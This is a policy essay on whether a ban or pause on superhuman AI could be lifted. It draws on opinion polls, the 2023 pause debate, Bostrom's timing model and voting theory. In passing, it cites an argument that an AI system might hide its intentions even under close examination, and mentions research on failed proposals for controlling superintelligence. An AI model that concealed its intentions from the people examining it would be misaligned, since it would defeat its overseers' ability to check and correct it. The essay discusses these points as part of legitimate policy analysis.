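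The public would be especially hard to persuade if approval depended on China. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China in which people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least. If the Statement's "broad scientific consensus" had to include scientists in both countries, some American voters might discount it.

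Some voters might ask an AI model. In the Collective Intelligence Project's international study *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, respondents trusted only public research institutions and family doctors more than their AI chatbots. Labow reports that 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the 2026 midterms.

One in five respondents in the Bryson Gillette survey trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 26% among people who scored high on AI knowledge and 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term impact. People who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions were also more likely to trust nobody than those who favored it or had ambiguous views. Distrust is therefore especially common among the voters a certifier would have to convince.

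### Whether people want a direct say

In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 survey, 66% agreed that decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life should require democratic support, 10% disagreed and 24% were not sure. That level of agreement was among the lowest for the survey's more than 30 principles, and "democratic support" need not mean a referendum.

Fathom's results also suggest that a direct say is not a high priority. People preferred shared decision-making on AI to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%, but only 43% rated community input very important, compared with 90% for children's safety. Many people seem more eager to take decisions away from companies than to make those decisions themselves. If so, they might accept a mandate requirement that left most of the judgment to scientists and asked voters only to confirm it.

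### Two readings of conditional support

On a hopeful reading, the public is open to persuasion. Good evidence from a trusted source could win over the 34% who would allow superhuman AI once it is confirmed safe. They may also see benefits in it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, about as many as the 66% who called possible human extinction a good reason not to.

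On a pessimistic reading, people say oversight should be loosened "only after confirmation" but would not believe anyone who gave that confirmation. No evidence would then satisfy them, and requiring a popular mandate would block loosening indefinitely.

The table shows how much the result of a national vote on lifting a ban on superhuman AI would depend on who certifies that it is safe. In this scenario, everyone who said "never" votes no, everyone who favored development anyway votes yes, and the 4% who were unsure don't vote. The 34% vote yes only if they believe the certifier, so the table applies the levels of trust from earlier polls to them.

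| Certifier | Share of the 34% convinced | Yes vote if the ambiguous group splits evenly | Yes vote if the whole ambiguous group agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government (Pew) | 33% | 37% | 45% |
| Independent experts (Anthropic's survey) | 43% | 40% | 49% |
| Independent experts (Gallup) | 72% | just over 50% | 59% |
| A certifier everyone believes | 100% | 60% | 69% |

If the government is the certifier, the ban stays even if the whole ambiguous group votes to lift it. Certification by independent experts might win a simple majority, but Gallup's 72% probably overstates trust in them, since people can want experts to run the tests without believing the results. A two-thirds rule would require almost complete trust. However, the calculation assumes the "never" group stays at 30%, and some of those people might reconsider if they saw years of safe use in other countries.

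These polls can't distinguish between the two readings, because no pollster told respondents that a particular body had declared the technology safe. A survey experiment could include a question like this: "Suppose that after two years of tests, [certifier] announced that superhuman AI can be kept under human control. Would you vote to allow its development or to keep the ban?" Each respondent would see one certifier chosen at random, such as a federal agency under a Democratic president, the same agency under a Republican, the National Academy of Sciences, an international scientific panel or the company that built the system. A comparison group would see only the voting question.

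If the public is open to persuasion, at least one certifier should raise the yes vote more than 4 or 5 points above the comparison group's, assuming about 1,000 people in each group. If all the groups answered similarly, the pessimistic reading would look more plausible. The pollster could then show the full list of certifiers to everyone who had said "only after confirmation" and count how many rejected them all.

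## The argument over whether an AI pause would ever be lifted

Writers on AI risk argued about permanent pauses two years before the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months, and that autumn a group of researchers and campaigners debated what a pause would lead to. They mostly considered pauses that governments would impose and lift without a popular vote. But several of their reasons for expecting a pause to drag on, such as the difficulty of proving AI safe and the fear of losing jobs, apply to voters at least as much as to governments.

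### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) made the fullest case that a pause might not end. Barnett divided technology moratoriums into those that end quickly and those that become bans. He added two examples from nuclear power to show other ways a restriction can last.

| Restriction | What happened, according to Barnett |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, 1974 | Ended quickly |
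| Some genetic screening, 2013 | Ended quickly |
| Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Ended quickly |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | Became a treaty ban in 1963 |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing, various dates | Became bans that may never end |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Began as a three-month moratorium, then became part of a complete phase-out |
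| US nuclear power | Remained legal, but capacity has been flat since 1990 |

Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary AI pause by default. He argued that nobody knows how to strictly prove that a new AI system is safe, because the system might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that companies could supply such proof within decades if the law demanded it. In the meantime, people with other motives, such as fear for their jobs or a preference for the status quo, could take over the ban.

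Ending the pause would also seem riskier the longer it lasted. Computers would keep getting cheaper, so companies could make years of progress very quickly once they were free to train new models. Researchers call this stored-up potential a compute overhang. A government that expected such a jump might keep extending the pause.

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world without restrictions. He defined advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work cheaply. The estimate also covers outright bans and regulation strict enough to work like a ban, so it is not the chance that a temporary pause would become indefinite. A pause that ended after 15 years could still count as indefinite under this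 definition. Barnett did not find a truly permanent pause particularly plausible.

### What kept earlier moratoriums in force

Barnett did not say how he chose his examples, and a handful of cases can't show how often moratoriums become permanent. Bans that are still in force are easier to remember than short moratoriums that ended decades ago, so lasting restrictions may look more common than they are.

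Some of the examples also fit his two groups badly. The Soviet Union and the United States resumed nuclear testing in 1961, so the 1963 treaty was a new agreement rather than a moratorium that had stayed in place. Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed course after the Fukushima accident, so the 2011 moratorium was partly a return to the older policy. Gain-of-function research may belong in both groups, since Tegmark said in Shapira's debate that the US government had restricted it again.

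Barnett mentions no popular vote in any of these cases. The 1974 moratorium was voluntary, so the scientists who observed it could end it themselves. The 2013 moratorium was the Food and Drug Administration's, and governments negotiated the test ban. The examples are therefore evidence of how long experts and officials keep restrictions they are free to lift, but only indirect evidence about the effect of requiring a popular mandate. Laws in some US states that require voters to approve new nuclear plants are a closer precedent.

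Public opinion seems to be only one of several things keeping restrictions in place. It probably matters for human cloning and heritable gene editing, which Barnett says people fear. But Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, attributes the halt in US nuclear construction to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tightened its rules until new plants no longer made economic sense. The public can approve of a technology and still not get it if it is too expensive to build. The same could happen with AI if voters agreed to lift a ban but regulators then required safety tests that no company could afford.

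### Long halts without disaster

Barnett objected to an indefinite pause largely because enforcing it might require mass surveillance. Training an AI model gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve, so governments would eventually have to watch everyone with a computer. He tentatively concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

Heninger replied that ordinary institutions have stopped technologies for decades while the rest of society carried on. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Regulation stifled the nuclear industry while other industries kept growing, though probably a little more slowly than they would have with cheaper electricity. Heninger wrote that someone who learned in 1978 that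 the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might instead have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse.

Heninger qualifies these dates in a footnote. The 45 years run from the start of construction on one plant in 1978 to the completion of another in 2023. Work on the second plant began in 2013, so the country went about 35 years without starting a new one. Builders also completed a reactor in 2016 that they had begun in 1973. His other examples include geoengineering, where opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even research, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He also acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons but kept developing them.

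Heninger accepts that a long halt to AI is plausible and disputes only how bad it would be. If anything, his examples make an indefinite pause look more likely, because they show that maintaining one wouldn't require a police state. Most of his evidence concerns halts of about 50 years, which he considers useful for thinking about a 100-year pause but much less useful for a 1,000-year one.

Heninger argues that an institution cannot last longer than a generation unless it convinces young people that it is worth keeping. Support for restrictions on AI does not currently look weak among young Americans, because their concern about AI has grown sharply since 2024.

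The blogger Scott Alexander also doubted that a long halt requires a police state. In *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post about the debate, he pointed out that California has effectively banned home construction without becoming a police state. But he thought people who dislike AI enough to support a ban would stop supporting it when it interfered with their laptops. If he is right, voters might one day approve looser rules because the ban had become a nuisance, even if they trusted AI no more than before, which would fit the thermostatic response.

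### "Until proven safe"

Barnett's point about proof came up again in October 2025, when Dean Ball criticized the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced part of the exchange. Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet if the signers had just said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" condition concerned him because he didn't understand how existing research could proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

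Alexander defended the Statement as a way to show how many people share a goal before anyone works out a plan. He also asked why Ball's imagined version of the ban would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark made his comparison with child labor, and Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice. In these replies, neither Alexander nor Tegmark explained how the prohibition would end, and both defended the signers' right to leave that question for later.

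In Shapira's debate a few weeks later, Ball argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and have to build at least large parts of it in a controlled setting. A ban on building it would then block the evidence needed to lift the ban. He added that if the government exempted one approved group, that group would have a dangerous monopoly.

A law could weaken both objections by allowing more than one group to do supervised research. David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate, suggested something similar in the comments on Barnett's essay. He compared it to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory work that improves power plants. Experts could then approve particular kinds of AI as evidence came in. This would not satisfy people who think that even a test could end in catastrophe. They would still face the trap, and would have to rely on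 theory or on experiments with weaker systems.

The Statement calls for broad scientific consensus, which scientists can reach without strict proof, and does not use the word "proven". Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In the debate that Shapira published, Ball noted that regulators don't make plane manufacturers prove that a plane will never crash. Tegmark agreed, and said that builders of nuclear reactors have to show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

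Barnett's point about proof is therefore much weaker against a rule that sets a limit on risk. Such a limit could still take decades to meet. Tegmark said that he and his students found that the most popular proposal for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Voters might also set a higher standard than scientists do. The Future of Life Institute's own poll asked people about a pause until advanced AI "is proven safe", and some of those who supported it may have wanted literal proof.

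Some supporters avoid the question of whether a pause would be lifted. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Stuart Russell said the Statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On this view, it resembles the rules for new medicines, which stay in force permanently while individual products meet them. But the comparison leaves out the Statement's second condition, strong public buy-in, which no company can meet through safety work alone.

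Ball supports some AI regulation. In 2025 he supported California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary, Ball worries more broadly that early rules could lock in the wrong tools and institutions.

### Whether any earlier technology would have passed

A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions. The reader thought new technologies had always caused moral panics and the conditions were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever.

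The objection is convincing on safety. Nobody could have shown in advance that cars would be safe, and they were not. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark answered that societies could learn from their mistakes with fire and cars, adding fire codes and seat belts later, but can't do this with hydrogen bombs or superintelligence, where a single mistake may be irreversible. Whether earlier technologies are a fair comparison therefore depends on how likely an irreversible disaster is. Tegmark put the risk of losing control of superintelligence at over 90% without regulation, while Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people well below 1%.

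The objection about public buy-in is flawed because alarm about a technology doesn't mean that most people oppose it. Millions of people bought cars and cellphones while others worried about them, but nobody held a vote beforehand, so their history can't show how one would have gone. It does suggest that people usually accept a technology by using it, which a prohibition on superintelligence would prevent. The public would have to judge superintelligence from experience with weaker AI, from other countries or from what experts said.

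### Fear for jobs and other motives

Barnett's warning that people with other motives could take over a ban has the best support. In Shapira's debate, Ball imagined a law under which the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He said he wouldn't support it but wouldn't worry much about the results. A panel that included union representatives and considered job losses would be different, because it might block a safe, useful model. Tegmark agreed that this could happen.

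Tegmark also described the different motives of the Statement's supporters. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Others, from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, feared that superintelligence would leave workers dependent on handouts. Religious leaders thought it would harm human dignity. Better safeguards could address Mullen's concern, but a perfectly controlled superintelligence could still take people's jobs or offend religious beliefs.

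Under a mandate requirement, people with these concerns could vote against lifting a pause and would not need to capture a regulator. There may be many of them, since most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Barnett describes such people as hijacking a pause, which is reasonable if the pause exists only to make AI safe. But the Statement calls for public buy-in without limiting the reasons for refusing it, so voting no to keep a job would be within the rule.

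### Repeated postponement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this debate, warned in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a brief moratorium could turn into a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever making it permanent. He asked when it would be best to launch superintelligence, considering only people alive today. He assumed that a successful launch would let medicine raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years, while a failed one would kill everyone.

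For someone who wants only to live as long as possible, Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies waiting until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105.

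| Remaining years of life without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk | Best waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |

Nobody in this example would want an indefinite pause. But many voters would surely reject a 19% risk of killing everyone, and people who doubt the promise of 1,400 years have much less reason to accept that risk. Bostrom cautions that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances.

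Bostrom suggests two ways in which a pause could outlast its planned end. First, people often give far more weight to immediate costs than to distant ones, so a government may postpone the launch each time the date arrives, as a swimmer may keep putting off entering cold water. Second, decision-makers change over time. If those in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless one dominant actor or an international body controlled the timing.

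A referendum should in principle reduce the second problem, because the electorate includes the old and the sick, who gain most from an early launch in Bostrom's model. But older Americans do not seem to see AI this way. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, they were more likely than young voters to put the public interest before innovation.

How a pause begins may also affect how long it lasts. Bostrom argues that a leading company that pauses on its own will resume when a competitor catches up. In his view, a government moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatizes superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He sees an even greater risk of permanence in a worldwide ban, because AI development could not continue elsewhere. He offers no data for this ranking, but it suggests a problem for the Statement's supporters. They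 probably need a mass movement to win a prohibition, and the same movement could make the public less willing to lift it.

### The feared jump and the pressure to lift a ban

The size of the compute overhang depends on what stops during a pause. Barnett wrote that the price of computing has halved every two to three years. If it keeps halving every two and a half years, the same budget would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause. He also cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halves every nine months. If that trend continued too, the effective increase would be about 165,000-fold. Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries.

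PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, says governments should consider limiting advances in computing hardware and the publication of training algorithms. These limits would reduce the jump in AI capabilities after a pause and make ending it less frightening. They would also restrict more people, including those who only want a faster computer. None of Barnett's historical examples shows a government extending a moratorium because it feared a sudden jump, so this part of his argument remains speculative.

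Cheaper computing also makes a ban harder to keep. Barnett calculated that even if governments raised the cost of computer hardware by 1,000%, a decade of progress could bring it back down to its original level. According to Astral Codex Ten, most participants in the 2023 debate thought a pause would have to be temporary. When Alexander entered drastic limits on computing into an online forecasting tool, its date for transformative AI moved from 2040 to 2070 at the latest, which would still be a delay of up to 30 years.

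In the same debate, the researcher Nora Belrose predicted that lifting a pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to safety research, but also that progress in countries outside the pause would push governments to end it quickly. Manheim came to accept that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he was not persuaded that a policy would stay in place indefinitely after people agreed it no longer mattered, and he thought most people who were pessimistic about AI would respond to evidence that a particular system was safe.

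Some supporters of an AI pause might never want it lifted. In the dialogue *Deconfusing pauses*, one supporter wants a moratorium of years or decades only if it eventually ends, while the other is closer to supporting an indefinite one. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll showed that the public is also divided on this.

International rivalry could prevent a pause, or end it before any vote on lifting it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that rival states do not trust each other enough to keep such an agreement. If one of them broke it and built superintelligence, voters elsewhere could still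 refuse to lift their own country's ban, but they could no longer decide whether the technology should exist.

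## How a required vote works: the default, the proposal and the threshold

In political economists' models of required votes, the result depends on public opinion and also on what voters get if they reject the proposal, who writes it and how many votes it needs to pass. The same electorate can therefore block one kind of loosening of AI oversight and approve another.

### The agenda-setter model

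*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending, such as school budgets. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. Voters can't hold out for a budget they would prefer to both the proposal and the fallback.

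The same reasoning applies to the earlier 0-to-10 scale of AI oversight, on which 10 is a ban and the median voter wants 6. Suppose each voter prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. A default of 10 is 4 points from the median voter's ideal, so that voter will accept any proposal between 2 and 10. Everyone who wants less oversight than the median voter also prefers such a proposal to the default, so it wins a majority.

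If the default is 7, only proposals between 5 and 7 win. If it is 6, no change wins until opinion moves. In general, when the median voter wants m and the default d is stricter than that, a looser proposal x wins if

2m − d < x < d

If a third of voters want a level of oversight above 7, a proposal that needs two-thirds of the vote has to satisfy a voter whose ideal level is 7.

| Default | Looser rules that win a simple majority | Looser rules that win two-thirds |
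|---|---|---|
| 10 | Between 2 and 10 | Between 4 and 10 |
| 8 | Between 4 and 8 | Between 6 and 8 |
| 7 | Between 5 and 7 | None |
| 6 | None | None |

With a default of 7 and a two-thirds rule, the rules stay at 7 even though most voters would prefer 6. Under the same two-thirds rule, voters could still loosen the rules considerably if the default were 10.

The table also shows why a very strict default can backfire on its supporters. A proposer who wants as little oversight as possible can get the rules down to just above 2 if the default is 10, but only to just above 5 if it is 7. Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern with budgets. The worse the default is for voters, the more an official who wants high spending can get them to approve. In Oregon, a school district's default budget depended on its spending in 1916, so they predicted that districts that had spent little that year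 would later spend more than similar districts that had spent a lot.

This effect depends on a single proposer controlling the ballot. If rival groups could also put proposals to the voters, one of them could offer 5 or 6 and beat the proposal just above 2. Campaigners who want strict oversight therefore have good reason to care who is allowed to write the question.

Voters may also fear too little oversight more than too much. Suppose the median voter's ideal level is 6, and they mind each missing point of oversight twice as much as each excess point. With a default of 10, that voter would accept nothing looser than 4, because being 2 points short would be as bad for them as being 4 points over.

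Romer and Rosenthal's model covers a single vote in which everyone takes part and knows what each option would bring. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) later extended it to uncertain turnout and a series of elections. A series of votes could help voters, who might reject a proposal of 3 if they expected an offer of 5 two years later. The model's single scale is also a simplification, since someone might want strict rules on bioweapons and loose ones on chatbots.

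### The June 2026 choices as votes

The policy choices in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey can stand in for votes. Suppose the default is the survey's temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's. A proposal to replace it with mandatory safety standards would win 66% to 21%, or with 76% of those who expressed a view. A proposal to replace it with no regulation would lose 17% to 63%, and would still lose if everyone who was unsure voted for it.

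These results fit the agenda-setter model. If no regulation is scored 0, standards 5 and a ban 10, the median voter's ideal must be above 5, because the ban beats no regulation, and below 7.5, because standards beat the ban. The score of 5 for standards is a guess, but an ideal of 6 is at least consistent with the answers. Once standards became the default, further loosening would be very hard, because hardly anyone preferred no regulation to standards.

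Standards would easily win a simple majority against the ban. Under a two-thirds rule, the outcome depends on the 13% who weren't sure:

| What the unsure 13% do | Yes vote for standards | Two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| Don't vote | 76% | Passes |
| Split evenly | 72.5% | Passes |
| All vote no | 66% | Fails narrowly |

Only about 1 in 20 of the unsure respondents would have to vote yes for the proposal to reach two-thirds. Among people with a view, 71% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans preferred standards to the ban. Even Republicans preferred the ban to no regulation, by 56% to 24%.

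A drafter could make the test harder by counting people who stay home, for example by requiring yes votes from half of all eligible voters. At 60% turnout, a 76% yes vote would then come from only 46% of eligible voters, and the ban would stay.

The survey is still a weak forecast of a vote. Nobody had campaigned on the question, and the respondents' answers had no consequences. The country also had no such ban in June 2026, so choosing it meant a drastic change. If the ban were already law, any reluctance among voters to change things would work against replacing it.

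### From polls to ballots

Large majorities in polls often shrink at the ballot box. Grossmann (2022), in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, interviewed Jonathan Robinson, who compared about 200 state ballot measures with estimates of opinion in the same states, together with Christopher Warshaw and John Sides. Opinion and votes were clearly related, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7. But the most popular proposals tended to do much worse than the polls suggested. An estimated 86% of people in Nevada supported background checks for all gun sales, yet a 2016 measure to require them got 50.4%. Voters in Maine rejected a similar measure that year by 52% to 48%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?*

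Popular conservative measures, such as requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion, also did worse than polls suggested, so the shrinkage is not a bias against liberal proposals. Some of the gap may arise because the researchers estimated state opinion from national surveys, whose questions were simpler than the ballot text. The data journalist G. Elliott Morris adds in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) that polls of all adults include people who don't vote. He doubts that this explains the whole gap, since it should not lower support for popular conservative measures.

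Some polls do come close to the vote. The Fulcrum cites a Maine measure against foreign spending in elections, which won 86% of the vote. A national survey had found 79% support for the idea. A commentary in The Hill notes that background checks won in three of the four states that voted on them, and disputes that ballot results measure opinion better than polls do. Under a mandate requirement, though, the ballot result determines whether the requirement is met.

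One explanation for the gap is status quo bias, a preference for existing arrangements because they exist. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly varied the ballot wording of five policies affecting minority rights. The wording changed the share voting for a measure by 5 to 8 percentage points and affected the least informed people most. Few voters know much about AI safety rules, so the effect could be at least as large in votes on those rules.

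Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023), in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?*, ran similar experiments on health care, family leave, abortion, guns and marijuana. Some respondents read an ordinary policy question, while others read that the policy would replace the current system. They concluded that status quo bias probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between polls and ballot results, and that the effect did not always go in the expected direction. A pollster could run the same test on AI by telling half the respondents that a ban is already in force and asking them whether to keep or replace it.

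People may also give pollsters the answer they think is popular. The economist Patricia Funk compared Swiss survey answers with actual votes and found that respondents tended to side with the majority in surveys. The gap between the two varied by policy area and was among the largest for immigration and international integration.

### What happens to support during a campaign

Support for change usually falls as a vote approaches. Renwick (2014), in *Don't trust your poll lead*, compared polls from the last month of the campaign with the results of 34 referendums. Support for the "yes" side, which nearly always meant change, fell in 23 and rose in 11. The falls added up to 13 times as much as the rises. Renwick's main explanation is that voters who are unsure what a change would do stick with what they know.

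Support for California's ballot measures also tended to fall before the vote. *Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions?* (Jarvis, 2013) covers 89 measures from 1998 to 2010, using polls that read out the official ballot text. The first poll came about four months before the vote on average. Among people with an opinion, support fell by nearly 11 points between that poll and the vote. Of the 70 measures that led in the first poll, 38 passed.

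The yes side usually lost ground because undecided voters voted no. As a share of everyone polled, support changed by only 1.4 points on average, while opposition grew by nearly 18. It therefore seems optimistic to assume that the unsure 13% in the June survey would split evenly. If they mostly voted no, as undecided Californians did, the proposal for standards would get close to 66%, about the two-thirds threshold.

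A campaign can also persuade voters that a modest change will lead to a bigger one. City Journal's *Ballot Initiatives Go Bust* describes an Illinois measure to tax high incomes at higher rates. About two-thirds of voters supported it in spring polls, but it got 45% after opponents warned that taxes would eventually rise for everyone else. Opponents of replacing an AI ban with standards could warn that companies would soon weaken the standards.

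The next table applies these changes to the 76% who preferred standards to a ban.

| Assumed change | Yes vote | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | Passes | Passes |
| 8 points lower, the largest wording effect (Barber and colleagues) | 68% | Passes | Passes narrowly |
| 11 points lower, the average fall in California (Jarvis) | 65% | Passes | Fails narrowly |
| 22 points lower, as in Illinois (City Journal) | 54% | Passes | Fails |
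| 36 points lower, as in Nevada (Grossmann) | 40% | Fails | Fails |

The first three rows are more likely than the last two, because each of the last two rests on a single measure chosen for how far off its polls were. Replacing the ban with standards would therefore probably succeed under a simple majority if opinion stayed as it was in June. Under a two-thirds rule, the result would be very uncertain.

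Voters often approve change in national referendums. Fisher and Renwick (2016), in *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums?*, counted 268 referendums in democracies since 1990, excluding Switzerland. Change won a majority of votes cast in 186 of them (69%), but only 106 (40%) passed, because many countries also require a minimum turnout or approval by a minimum share of all eligible voters.

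A turnout rule can let opponents defeat a proposal by staying home. In Italy in 1999, 91.5% of those voting backed a change, but it failed because turnout was 49.6% and the law required 50%. Suppose a vote on replacing the AI ban had the same rule, 60% of the electorate intended to vote, and 76% of those people favored the change. If they all voted, the proposal would pass. If the opponents stayed home, turnout would fall to 46% and the ban would survive.

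Late in a campaign, the bias toward the status quo is small. Across 99 referendums with polls in the last ten days of the campaign, the status quo did 3.3 points better on average than in the polls. Without the cases where the polls were badly wrong, the difference was 1.5 points. Most of the fall in support for a proposal therefore seems to happen earlier, when voters first hear the arguments.

The government's position may matter more. Fisher and Renwick found only 21 referendums in which the prime minister opposed the change, and the change took effect in one of them, when Malta legalized divorce in 2011. The day after they published this, Britain voted to leave the European Union against its prime minister's advice. The referendum scholar Lawrence LeDuc wrote in The Conversation's *Why did Britain vote for change* that he had expected a narrow win for staying, partly because undecided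 voters often move toward the less risky option.

Renwick describes conditions under which support for change can hold or grow. Voters may have made up their minds long before the campaign, as Scots had about their own parliament in 1997. They may want to punish an establishment that opposes the change. Or campaigners may convince them that rejecting the change is the greater risk, as happened when European governments asked voters to reconsider treaties they had rejected. Supporters of looser AI rules could try this last approach by arguing that a rival country was about to build the banned technology. The argument about China has had only a modest effect in polls, but a system that a rival had already built might persuade more voters than the prospect of one.

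Averages from past campaigns can't predict a particular AI vote. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns*, Petitpas and Sciarini followed opinion on two California sports-betting measures and two Swiss measures on tax and climate. The campaigns generally helped people learn where their party stood and vote in line with their own views of the arguments, but how much they learned varied considerably by measure.

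### When voters don't know whether they would gain

Voters can reject a change that most of them would welcome afterward, even if they are rational and have no special attachment to the status quo. Fernandez and Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that this can happen when people know how many will gain but not who.

Suppose a proposal to loosen AI rules would affect 100 voters. Forty know they will gain. Of the other 60, 15 will gain and 45 will lose the same amount, and none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 has a 25% chance of gaining 1 and a 75% chance of losing 1, so the expected result is

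0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5

All 60 vote no, and the proposal fails by 60 to 40, although 55 people would have gained from it.

Fernandez and Rodrik developed the argument to explain opposition to free trade. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, businesses opposed trade reforms, but authoritarian governments imposed them anyway. Businesses later became the strongest defenders of the new policies. Before the reforms, it was hard to predict which industries and firms would do well.

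The same uncertainty can lead voters to approve a change that most of them will regret. Suppose 10 voters know they will gain, while 20 of the other 90 will gain 9 each and 70 will lose 2 each. Each of the 90 has an expected gain of about 0.4, so everyone votes yes. The 70 who lose then know it and can repeal the change at the next vote. After a rejection, nobody learns who would have gained, so voters have no reason to change their minds. Over time, this difference favors the status quo.

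The economist Antonio Ciccone questioned this conclusion in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004). A reform encourages people to move into activities that benefit from it, and those who move will then vote to keep it. If a looser AI rule created new businesses and jobs, their owners and workers might defend it even if they would have opposed it beforehand. Voters would then find it harder to undo a mistake than Fernandez and Rodrik's model suggests.

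Their model probably describes fear of losing work better than fear of catastrophe. Everyone would lose in a catastrophe, so uncertainty about who would gain doesn't matter. Even on jobs, people may not judge their own odds as the model assumes. The Quinnipiac University poll showed that many people expect AI to reduce job opportunities but aren't worried about their own jobs. If many of the 60 uncertain voters believed the losses would fall on others, the proposal could pass.

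Compensation could also win them over. In the first example, the 55 winners could repay the 45 losers in full and each keep about 18% of their gain. But Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the winners might stop paying once the change was in place, since they would then be the majority. Voters who expected this would still vote against the change.

A trial of looser rules would help by showing voters who gains. If officials loosened the rules in one industry or state, voters elsewhere could see what happened to people like themselves. Voters could also learn from countries with looser rules. A rejected AI proposal might therefore do better at a later vote, unlike the rejected reforms in the model.

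### Delay and indefinite veto

A proposal that is unlikely to pass any single vote can still be likely to pass eventually if the vote is repeated. Suppose the public votes every two years and each vote has a 20% chance of success, regardless of earlier results. The chance that all five votes in ten years fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 67%. The table gives the result for other chances of success.

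| Chance of approval at each vote | Approval within 10 years | Approval within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

With a 20% chance, the average wait is ten years. Under these assumptions a mandate requirement causes delay, and approval comes eventually.

But the votes would not be independent, because most people who vote no will still have the same opinion two years later. Pew's measure of concern about AI has hardly moved since 2023. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that the public would approve at every vote and an 80% chance that it would refuse every time. The chance of at least one approval in ten years would then be 20%, the same as for the first vote alone.

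Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the public will never approve and a 50% chance that it is persuadable, with a 40% chance of approving at each vote. The first vote again has a 20% chance of passing, but the chance of approval within ten years is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%, instead of 67%. If all five votes fail, the chance that the public will never approve rises from 50% to 93%, and the sixth vote has only about a 3% chance of passing. Repeated defeats are therefore good evidence that a delay is turning into a veto, unless something important has changed since the last vote.

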